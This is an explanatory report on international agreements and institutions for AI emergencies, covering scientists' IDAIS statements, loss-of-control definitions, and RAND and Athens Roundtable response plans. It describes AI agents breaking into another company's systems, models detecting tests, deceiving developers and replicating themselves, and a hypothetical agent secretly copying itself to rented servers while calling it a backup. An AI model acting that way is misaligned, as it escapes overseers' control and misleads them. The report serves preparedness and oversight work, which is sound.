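# International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies: what scientists proposed and what governments have in place

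## What an AI emergency agreement would have to settle

In an AI emergency preparedness agreement, states agree before a crisis how to detect, report and respond to a severe AI incident. Chinese and Western scientists called for such agreements at a meeting in Venice in September 2024. Two years later, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems, around 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower request, for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

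Others doubt that anything new is needed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Part of this disagreement comes from the word "emergency", which covers quite different kinds of events.

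### Three kinds of AI emergency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as job losses, mostly build up over years and are hardly emergencies. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control. Emergency planners have reason to treat these two separately, because an operator can normally switch off a system that is merely unreliable.

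In an ordinary malfunction, the operators still control the system, but it invents facts, writes faulty code or gives bad advice. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make such failures more dangerous because the harm may come before anyone can step in. Such failures cross borders because hospitals, banks and software firms in many countries may rely on the same model, so one fault appears in all those places at once.

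In malicious use, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The gravest worries are cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The attacker, the model and the victim may be in three different countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights the added difficulty of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring their use. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that scientists who met in London in April 2026 warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

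Loss of control is a situation in which one or more AI systems act outside human control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Published definitions broadly agree on the lack of human control but differ on how hard it must be to regain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path back to control, but it also counts cases in which people passively cede control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses a looser definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system,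 regardless of how hard it would be to regain control.

The wording determines which incidents count as a loss of control. If agents escape a test environment and engineers stop them within days, the event falls outside the strictest definition, because the engineers regained control at a tolerable cost. It may well count under the wording used by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the panel's whole framing of the OpenAI incident. They see a failure of corporate oversight, and they fear that talk of lost control makes company misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from legal liability. The two readings overlap, since the panel itself named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Its graver concern was that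 current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

Loss of control may cross borders more easily than any other kind of emergency, because a model is a set of files that can run on suitable hardware anywhere. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system works against human control, from accidental ones, in which many AI systems react to each other faster than people can follow, much as trading programs do in a flash crash.

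In the first hours, an official may not know what kind of incident it is. A system that is evading oversight may be following someone's instructions, and hidden instructions on a web page may have hijacked an agent whose owner meant no harm.

### Preventing, reporting, responding and agreeing in advance

Discussions of AI emergencies often fail to distinguish four activities. Prevention means keeping an incident from happening, for example by testing a model before release or isolating it from the internet. Reporting means passing information from a company to its government or from one government to another. Response means acting against an incident already under way. Agreement in advance means states settling how to handle the other three before they need to.

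Gruetzemacher complains that research has dealt almost entirely with prevention and very little with what to do once a system has escaped. The existing work follows a sequence familiar from computer security: detection, verification, response and recovery. Response has two steps. Containment cuts the system off from the data centres, networks and power it needs. Threat neutralisation then eliminates the system, which must happen before anyone lifts the containment, because a surviving copy could start up again.

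A contingency plan sets out in advance who does what if a specified emergency occurs. A company or a government can write one by itself, so agreement with other states has to be reached separately. A law may require a company to report an incident within hours but leave its government free to tell nobody abroad, and a contingency plan may give every ministry instructions without covering what other states will do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts capability-based risk assessment, tiered response protocols and rapid incident reporting as the core of emergency preparedness. All of these are worth having, but a country can have them without having agreed anything with other countries. The two functions that the October 2026 letter gives its proposed body, containment standards and an incident registry, also belong to prevention and reporting and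 would not determine who switches off which systems.

The case for agreeing beforehand is strongest where the response has to be fast. Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit-breakers" for accidental loss of control. These are automatic interventions set up in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading in a steep fall or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Adversarial cases call for escalation, in which officials authorise harsher measures step by step and keep each one in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. An automatic shutdown that spans several countries can work only if those countries have negotiated it in advance. To escalate across a border, a state must either coordinate with the other state or violate its sovereignty. The scheme is only a proposal, and it does not address detection, verification or geopolitics, which are much of what governments would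 have to negotiate.

### Unofficial dialogues and IDAIS

The Venice call came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial, or Track II, meetings of experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, and meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London followed. An organisation called the Safe AI Forum hosts them with local partners. Most participants are senior computer scientists and governance scholars from China and the West, joined by some company researchers and former politicians. The model is Pugwash, the Cold War conferences of scientists that Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits with influencing several arms control treaties. Participants sign IDAIS consensus statements as individuals, and the statements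 bind no government. The signatories therefore have to persuade governments, and IDAIS says they took their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) claims that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the statements in making policy, but this claim comes from the organisers' side.

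### Seven questions

An arrangement for AI emergencies is concrete to the extent that it answers seven questions, about detection, threshold, notice, content, authority, assistance and upkeep. A hypothetical incident makes the questions easier to tell apart. A company in country A has built a model, and copies of it are running on servers in A, B and C. Nobody knows who put them there.

An agreement would have to settle who must detect an incident, a job that now falls mostly to developers. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with limited independent checking, and that there is no consensus on the best warning signs. Tests can mislead because models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. *AI Agents,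 Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. In the invented case, the first to notice might be an engineer at the company in A or a cloud provider in B with an odd customer, and an agreement would have to require one or both of them to look for incidents.

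An agreement would have to set a notification threshold, the level of harm or danger at which someone must report an incident. This differs from a tripwire, which is a measurable sign, fixed in advance, that triggers a set action. That action might be a pause in training, with no report to anyone. A notification threshold also differs from a red line, which is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never have or show, such as copying itself without permission. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. A threshold of "impossible to regain control" would bring notice too late to be useful, while a threshold of any malfunction would give authorities too many reports of faulty chatbots. The definition of "loss of control" is also disputed, and if the duty to report applies only to such events, a company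 can avoid it by calling the event a security lapse. For the model in three countries, the trigger could be that a copy is running outside the company's own machines, whatever the cause.

An agreement would have to settle who is told about an emergency and how fast. Usually the company tells its own government, which then warns other governments, ideally over an incident channel, a standing line of communication for such warnings. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a highly capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet built up reserves elsewhere. If A's officials spend three days confirming the facts before they call B and C, that period may already be over.

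An agreement would have to settle what the notice must contain. The receiving officials need to know what to search for, what the system can do and what has already failed to stop it. B and C could act on a digital fingerprint of the model's files and a list of the accounts that rented the servers, but could do little with a message that A has "experienced an AI incident". Companies have reasons to withhold this information. They want to protect commercial secrets, and a detailed description of a security hole can help the next attacker. They may also fear that a report will be treated as a confession. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points to a partial remedy, the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

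An agreement would have to settle, before any incident, which office may order which action. A national response authority is a government body with the mandate, staff and legal power to detect AI incidents and act on them. Gruetzemacher ranks containment measures by severity. The mildest affect at most a single data centre, and a developer could take them alone. Harsher ones shut down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and cut network connections. The most extreme would turn off power and other critical infrastructure, perhaps harming billions of people, and would need the highest political authorisation. In A, the company can delete the copy on its own machines, but in B and C an official needs the legal power to make a cloud provider cut off a paying customer.

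An agreement would have to settle what help other states owe. They might preserve logs, lend specialists, search their own data centres or shut systems down at an agreed moment. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher proposes simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions as a circuit-breaker, to separate systems that are reacting to each other too fast. Acting at the same moment would also matter where one copy of a model can restore another. If countries A and B wipe their copies on Monday and country C waits until Thursday, the copy in C has three days in which to replace the other two. States would also have to decide who bears the cost when one country's shutdown cuts off services in another.

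The parties would have to settle how to exercise, fund and enforce the agreement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges a state's capacity to respond by, among other things, whether it has an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024 and reviews after incidents. Outsiders can look for these in public documents, though a published plan may never have been funded. Enforcement is harder still. The safety accord that six large AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters, and states are harder to compel than companies. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification can give countries more confidence that others are upholding shared commitments, and so widen what China and the United States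 might be willing to agree to. A joint drill the year before an emergency would show A and B whether anyone in C can be reached, and if C has promised to search its servers within a day, they will also want a way to check that it did.

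## The Venice scientists' statement of 2024

The Venice meeting lasted three days in early September 2024 and produced IDAIS's short *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its signatories expect AI systems to match or surpass human intelligence within decades, and think this may happen much sooner. They warn that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for humanity, and that the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist. They therefore want states to treat AI safety as a global public good. Economists use this term for something that benefits every country, including those that don't pay for it, which is why countries tend to underfund it. The signatories also want states to cooperate on safety even while they compete over capabilities.

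### What the signatories asked for

The signatories write that each state should develop an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its jurisdiction. Several governments had already founded AI Safety Institutes after two intergovernmental summits. The signatories praise these institutes and ask states to fund them properly, but describe their work as testing, research and standards-setting. None of that involves intervening in an incident, so the proposal goes well beyond what the institutes were doing. They do not say whether a government should give the job to its existing institute or to a new office.

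The national authorities would then work together on a global contingency plan for severe AI incidents and catastrophic risks. This is the statement's boldest idea for emergency planning, and it appears in one sentence of the introduction. The later section on emergency preparedness mentions only "contingency plans", in the plural, which experts and safety authorities should establish. It is hard to tell whether the signatories wanted one plan for all states or a collection of national plans that somebody would compare with each other.

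An international body would bring the national authorities together. It would help them develop and audit safety regulations, and it would make sure that states adopt a minimal set of preparedness measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories don't explain these measures, but an earlier statement in the series, IDAIS (2023), describes registration and disclosure. The signatories of that statement, which came from the first dialogue, held near Oxford, wanted mandatory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, so that governments would know which models exist. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of how their systems will behave.

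The statement does not clearly explain what tripwires are. It comes closest in its second proposal, a "Safety Assurance Framework" under which developers must show that a highly capable model is safe before they deploy it. The signatories suggest early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may cross a red line or come close to one. A model above such a threshold would face stricter testing. States could also require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the system is safe, before training or deployment continues. These measures apply to models still under their developer's control and do not cover what officials should do about a copy that has already escaped.

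Over time the body could also set standards and enforce them with verification methods, backed by incentives and penalties. The only penalty the signatories mention is making market access depend on compliance with global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had described this mechanism more fully six months earlier, with an international audit to determine whether a country's regulations met the global standard. The Venice statement includes the penalty in its Safety Assurance Framework but attaches none to hiding an incident or ignoring a contingency plan.

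Market access would be a poor tool for that purpose anyway, because trade measures take effect slowly and an escaped system may have to be found within hours. The threat of losing a market might persuade a government to set up a registry and a response authority beforehand, which would help. It would probably have more effect on smaller countries than on the United States or China, whose companies have large markets at home.

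The signatories order these steps but give no dates. National authorities come first, together with their work on a global plan. The signatories call the international body an "initial coordination mechanism", so it must also come early, and its enforcement powers would follow later. In the longer term they want an international regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks. States would eventually have to go further, towards "truly global governance", which the signatories do not explain.

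Starting with emergencies makes some sense. A government can set up a response authority without waiting for its rivals, whereas a ban on certain models needs the agreement of every country able to build them. People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can also agree to prepare for it, and the signatories ask for preparedness measures regardless of the timescale. But they also say the international body is needed to bring about the agreements, and states could hardly create that body without first agreeing on something. The plan leaves open who should act first internationally.

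### The text and the seven questions

The statement does best on detection, authority and upkeep, and even there it offers only outlines.

National authorities and developers would be responsible for detection. Developers would monitor their models after release, possibly with continuous automated checks on behaviour. In the hypothetical case of the model running in three countries, A's authority would know from registration which models its companies have built. Registration would help much less in B and C, where the copies run on rented servers and whoever put them there has registered nothing. The Venice text does not repeat the Oxford signatories' request that governments monitor large data centres, where such copies might turn up.

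The signatories say which kind of office should respond in each country but not what it may order. The only power they describe at any length applies before release, when independent experts could delay a model if its safety case did not convince them. An official in B who wanted a cloud provider to cut off a paying customer would have to rely on B's own law, because the statement does not propose such a power.

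The signatories gave more thought to how these arrangements would be maintained. Besides the audits and the market penalty, experts and authorities would regularly update a list of verified practices. Global research funds would pay to develop ways of checking the claims of developers and, later, of other states, through independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The statement does not mention exercises or provide a budget for the international body itself.

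The statement mentions a threshold and notice but defines neither. Its global plan is meant for "severe" incidents, with no criteria for severity. It calls for incident reporting without specifying who reports to whom, how fast, or whether a report ever has to cross a border. A's government could satisfy that wording and still leave B and C unaware of the copies on their servers.

The statement does not specify what a notice should contain, since the disclosures it asks for concern models in ordinary times. It does not cover assistance either, so A could not point to any promise by B to preserve logs or search a data centre. A global contingency plan would presumably have to cover both, but the signatories left the whole plan to authorities that mostly did not exist yet.

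### From Oxford to London

The scientists had been more definite about shutdown a year earlier, in the Oxford statement of 31 October 2023, which came out just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its signatories recommended red lines, with immediate termination of any system that crossed them. Termination would cover all copies, through "rapid and safe shut-down procedures", and governments would cooperate to build and keep the ability to carry it out. A, B and C would then at least know what they were trying to achieve, though not who gives the order or how to find the copies. For open-weight models, the aim may be unattainable.

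At the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines, which the Oxford signatories had not specified. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

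When the scientists added the red lines, they dropped the shutdown provision. The Beijing text aims to prevent any AI system from crossing a red line, and it puts the burden of proof on developers, who might use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. It contains no procedure for responding if a system does cross one.

According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the Venice meeting concentrated on mechanisms to enforce the Beijing red lines. The participants also returned to the possibility of failure, proposing response authorities and contingency plans, but they did not repeat the Oxford rule about terminating all copies. The only shutdown in the Venice text is automatic and would stop a model run outside the conditions it was designed for. A developer has to build in that shutdown, and anyone who steals the model's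 files may be able to remove it.

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive their makers. In IDAIS's published summary, the scientists ask for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring by developers, global red lines that can be verified, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, lists the same three requests in its *Special Edition* newsletter. Neither summary mentions contingency plans, emergency agreements or national response authorities. The scientists still propose an international body, but its job is now to coordinate standards and verification for the red lines.

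Concordia AI considers much of the Shanghai statement familiar but its urgency new. Earlier statements mostly described a future danger, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. It seems odd that emergency planning was no longer one of the main requests just as the scientists became more worried.

This may be partly because the subject had moved to another meeting. On the margins of the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue ended, six organisations held a workshop called "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI". Leaders of at least four of them had signed an IDAIS statement: Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The workshop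 followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it, and Concordia AI reported no conclusions from it.

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes its statement as a call for coordinated prevention. The statement deals with people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Near the end, it mentions loss of control as one of the future risks that current cybersecurity problems should warn us about. The full text, as published by Tsinghua AIR, does not propose a global contingency plan or a new international body.

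The London statement is more concrete than the Venice statement on some points. Its signatories say that the United States and China in particular have a responsibility to coordinate, whereas the Venice signatories named no country. They want governments and developers to set levels of cyberattack capability that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release, and to write these levels into a legal compact. This is the closest the series of statements has come to a working tripwire, although the levels have yet to be specified. The signatories also ask governments and industry to share indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats, which are the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attack, and they call it essential that the leading AI countries have arrangements for doing so. They want governments to invest in the ability to detect, contain and respond to biological threats.

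In the English version of the London text, the signatories see "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This error does no harm in a declaration, but if two governments had promised to warn each other above a certain level of damage, an error of that size could decide whether a warning was due.

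The open letter of October 2026 repeated some of the Venice proposals. Reuters reports that its signatories want advanced models to be cut off from external networks at first and placed under independent oversight, because they consider companies' voluntary commitments insufficient. They also want the proposed registry of security incidents to become public eventually. The scientists in Venice had suggested only that monitoring could include central databases to track incidents.

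### The version printed in Noema

Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, printed the Venice statement's three proposals in full, but the text differs slightly from the published statement, apparently because he used a draft that the signatories later revised. He also quoted the opening of the introduction but left out the two sentences that matter most for emergencies, which cover national authorities and the global contingency plan.

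The largest difference concerns money. In the Noema version, the independent research funds should eventually amount to a third of AI research and development. In the version IDAIS published, they should reach "a significant fraction" of it, which doesn't commit anyone to a particular sum. The Oxford and Beijing statements had also used the figure of one third, but there the scientists asked companies to spend a third of their own research budgets on safety, and governments to do likewise. Giving a third to independent funds would have demanded much more of companies if they had to pay for it, and signatories could plausibly have objected.

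The definition of a safety case also changed. In Noema, developers demonstrate a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner". The final text is stricter, since it requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

The section on emergency agreements is almost word for word the same in both versions. In the Noema version, the international body would help with the "eventual auditing" of safety regulations. The published version drops "eventual", which brings the audits forward. The participants may have agreed on the section early. It is also so general that there was little in it to object to.

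### Who signed and who heard about it

About thirty people signed in Venice, and the posts IDAIS lists beside their names include several in or close to governments and international bodies. In Singapore, Ong Chen Hui was assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam ran the country's AI Safety Institute from a university. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences belonged to the UN's advisory body on AI. Sebastian Hallensleben chaired CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee that writes European technical standards for AI.

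Other signatories had held high office. Mary Robinson had been President of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had sat on the Supreme Court of California, and Fu Ying had been a vice-minister of foreign affairs of China. Two signatories, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, worked for companies that build advanced models. No signatory was listed as a serving member of the US or Chinese government, although several Chinese signatories worked at state institutions.

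On the second day, the scientists presented the text to a group of policymakers who had joined them in Venice. According to the organisers' announcement, the group included former heads of state, but Robinson is the only one named in the published accounts. Officials seem to have been better represented at the two meetings in China, where the scientists also spoke to company executives. According to IDAIS, the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines.

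Hinton also met separately with two officials around the time of the Shanghai conference: Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member, and Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology. Concordia AI points out that the official summaries do not specify which AI risks came up. The scientists clearly have access to powerful people in China, but there is no record of whether they have used it to argue for a national response authority or a global contingency plan.

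### Is the statement too vague?

The technology site Futurism wrote that the statement made many recommendations but was "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they would arise. It also noted that the signatories do not say whether the new international body would be part of the United Nations.

The complaint about risks is only partly right, because the Venice text refers to the Beijing red lines, which clearly list dangerous behaviours. But neither statement explains how a system that crossed a line would go on to cause a catastrophe, and planners would need such scenarios to decide what to prepare for. The question about the United Nations is more damaging. A UN body would include nearly every country but would have to wait for many of them to agree. A small group of states with advanced AI companies could start sooner, but it would leave out countries where copies of a model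 might be running. The two kinds of body would probably produce quite different contingency plans, and the statement does not specify which one the signatories had in mind.

One can reply that a consensus statement sets an agenda and should not be read as a draft treaty. The signatories came from rival countries and had a few days together. They asked the international community to "consider setting up" certain processes, so they probably expected others to work out the details. Pugwash, the model for IDAIS, is a precedent. Einstein and Russell issued their manifesto in 1955, and the first conference met in 1957. Diplomats then wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, one of the agreements that Gardels credits to Pugwash's influence. More detail might also have led some scientists in Venice not to sign, and what happened to the one-third figure suggests that numbers were contentious.

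This is a fair defence of the missing deadlines and thresholds, which scientists could hardly have fixed in three days and which would probably have gone out of date. It is a weaker defence of the other omissions. The Oxford signatories needed only one sentence to say that a system which crosses a red line must be shut down in all its copies. Another sentence could have required a government that learns of an escaped model to warn the countries where it may be running. Such sentences would have set an agenda just as well and given officials something definite to accept or refuse.

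An agenda also needs people who keep promoting it. Pugwash kept working on nuclear weapons for decades, while IDAIS devoted its next two meetings to deception and to misuse. Other experts have since written more detailed plans for a loss of control, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which covers notification between the two governments. IDAIS itself did not develop the global contingency plan further, and by the London meeting the scientists who had proposed it were asking for other things.

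## The RAND and Athens plans for responding to loss of control

The Venice signatories asked for contingency plans but did not write one, and other experts have since tried to work out what people should do once a system is out of control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already examined the US government's ability to detect and respond to sudden AI threats, including loss of control, drawing on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. In July 2025 RAND, an American research institute that often advises governments, published a 61-page report solely on loss of control. In December 2025 the Athens Roundtable, a conference series on AI and the law, held a closed session in London on all kinds of serious AI incidents. Its organisers published recommendations from the session in February 2026.

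### What RAND's experts mean by loss of control

In RAND's report, Somani and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for cases where people fail to "adequately constrain" a general-purpose AI that acts on its own, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" results. Unlike the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they do not require control to be hard to regain, so an incident could count even if engineers ended it within a day. But "adequately" and "potentially" are open to interpretation. If a company stops a runaway agent before it harms anyone, its lawyers and safety staff could reasonably disagree about whether the incident was a loss of control.

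Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared this definition with several others and found no common meaning. They found the term just as unsettled in aviation, defence and nuclear power. They propose grading incidents by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes too little damage to meet the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

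A response plan matters most for the bounded cases, since a company can usually handle a deviation and nobody could respond to an extinction. RAND's definition does not separate these three cases. The scale from Stix and colleagues does, but it would be hard to use in the first hours of a real incident. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on it by economic impact, and nobody would know that early what the economic impact will be.

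Somani and colleagues name three warning signs: deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without help. Researchers have seen all three in advanced models. These signs are reasons to fear that a more capable model might escape oversight, but they do not prove that one has. A developer that catches a model lying in a laboratory test has a research problem that does not warrant an urgent call to a government minister.

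*AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a later paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tries to turn such signs into a scale. It runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Signs of level 4 include deliberate concealment by the system and three or more indicators in a single case. The scale seems better suited to tracking a trend than to judging one emergency, because the first serious escape would be an isolated incident, which suggests level 2, but might also involve concealment, a sign of level 4.

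### Who should do what, and what nobody can do yet

Somani and colleagues sort their recommendations into three stages and name the people responsible for each.

| Stage | Governments | Developers | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share information and track computing resources | Standardise tests and make them more reliable, together with researchers | Agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, with governments in the lead |
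| Escalation | Consider mandatory reporting; create disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers | Write escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises | Coordinate across sectors and borders, with the AI safety institutes |
| Containment and mitigation | Strengthen the security of model files and algorithms | Prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible | Research containment methods, build safety cases and foster a safety culture |

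Developers would therefore do most of the containment work. Governments would mainly gather information, and they are only advised to "consider" mandatory reporting, the recommendation that would probably affect companies most. None of the recommendations gives an official the power to order a shutdown.

Somani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and how safeguards would affect those capabilities, and that companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation. Ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are necessary but may not stop an advanced system. Somani and colleagues think that reliable containment will need advances in technical AI safety, so some of the measures they ask developers to prepare for the hardest cases do not exist yet.

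### One incident from first alarm to government decision

The hypothetical company in country A can be used to test these plans, starting before anyone knows that copies of its model are running in B and C. On a Saturday evening, the company's monitoring software flags an AI agent that its engineers use to debug code. The agent has rented servers from an outside cloud provider and sent several very large files there. In its notes, it describes the transfer as a routine backup.

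At the detection stage, the engineer on duty has to decide what the files show. They may contain the model itself, which would be a sign of replication and perhaps of deception. But a careless agent or a thief using the agent's password could have left the same traces. RAND's plan would give her better tests and an agreed list of criteria, but nobody has written the list yet, so for now she has to rely on her own judgement. Gruetzemacher treats verification as a separate stage, which in this case could easily take all night.

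Escalation begins inside the company. The engineer follows a protocol that lists whom to call, and if the company has followed RAND's advice, those people have practised. Somani and colleagues want the protocol to be well defined but leave its content to the developer. That includes who has the final say if, for example, the head of safety wants to suspend every agent in the company immediately and the head of engineering would rather wait until morning because a suspension would delay a product.

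On Sunday the company finds a second set of rented servers, in B. It has to tell its government only if A has made reporting mandatory. The recommendations do not specify a deadline or a receiving office. If the managers decide to keep quiet, a worried employee could use the disclosure channel that RAND recommends, provided that the government has created one and someone is monitoring it that day.

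At the same time, the company can start containment by withdrawing the agent's access, isolating its own machines, and asking the cloud providers to suspend the accounts. The provider in B may refuse to cut off a customer who has paid and broken no local law.

By Sunday night the matter has reached a minister in A. She could leave it to the company, order cloud providers in A to search for further copies, or warn B and C. Each choice has drawbacks, and RAND's recommendations include no rule for choosing among them. They also do not cover how the emergency ends. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, or may try to persuade people to release it. In his scheme, recovery includes repairing damage caused by the containment measures.

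RAND's later exercises suggest that these open choices would cause real trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 report. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks in which criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state had publicly backed. In the second round, an open-weight model with equal abilities and few safeguards appeared, and the government lost its leverage over the developer.

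This was a case of misuse, but the officials ran into the difficulties that the minister in A would face. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what was happening instead of responding. They could not assess the model independently, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis. One finding could help the minister with her third option. Participants thought specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

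IST reached a similar view from exercises that did concern loss of control. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario in which players took the roles of US departments and agencies and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible incident at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then a report that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence. IST ran exercises of this kind in April and June 2025, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of existing models. The designers of an exercise decide how hard it will be, so the results cannot show how a real government would perform. But the European officials and the American players had much the same difficulty deciding what kind of event they were in.

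### The Athens Roundtable

More than 140 people attended the seventh Athens Roundtable on 4 December 2025. The Future Society, the non-profit that organised it, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries for the session on incidents. They came from government, industry, civil society and universities, and included people from the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. The discussion built on an OECD workshop held in Paris three weeks earlier.

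The session took place under the Chatham House rule. The Future Society's staff transcribed the discussion, removed the names and analysed the text with the help of software. The rule probably made company employees and officials more willing to admit weaknesses, but readers of The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) cannot tell whether a complaint came from a regulator or a company it regulates.

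The participants' main complaint about institutions was that "response capacity exists on paper only". Many organisations have never tested their plans. Staff may have trained so long ago that they have forgotten the procedures, or the procedures may no longer fit what the models can do. Organisations often have not identified the other teams they would depend on or tested their communication channels under realistic conditions. Aviation and nuclear power require exercises to test such plans.

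A second weakness is that different bodies hold the technical expertise and the legal powers. AI safety institutes understand the models best but cannot enforce anything. Companies let them test models voluntarily, and the participants thought enforcement powers would damage this relationship. Regulators have legal powers but often lack the technical staff to use them well. The Future Society recommends that the two keep their separate roles and set up formal ways of working together. For the minister in A, the people who can explain the agent's behaviour and the people who can give orders would be in different offices, and someone would need to have connected them before Saturday.

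The Future Society also wants developers and major users of AI to show, before they release a high-risk system to the public, that they can respond to an incident. Regulators would run exercises with several organisations. Governments would create emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, named leaders and the necessary resources. Companies would install circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a preset level of risk. These recommendations give governments a much larger role than RAND's do.

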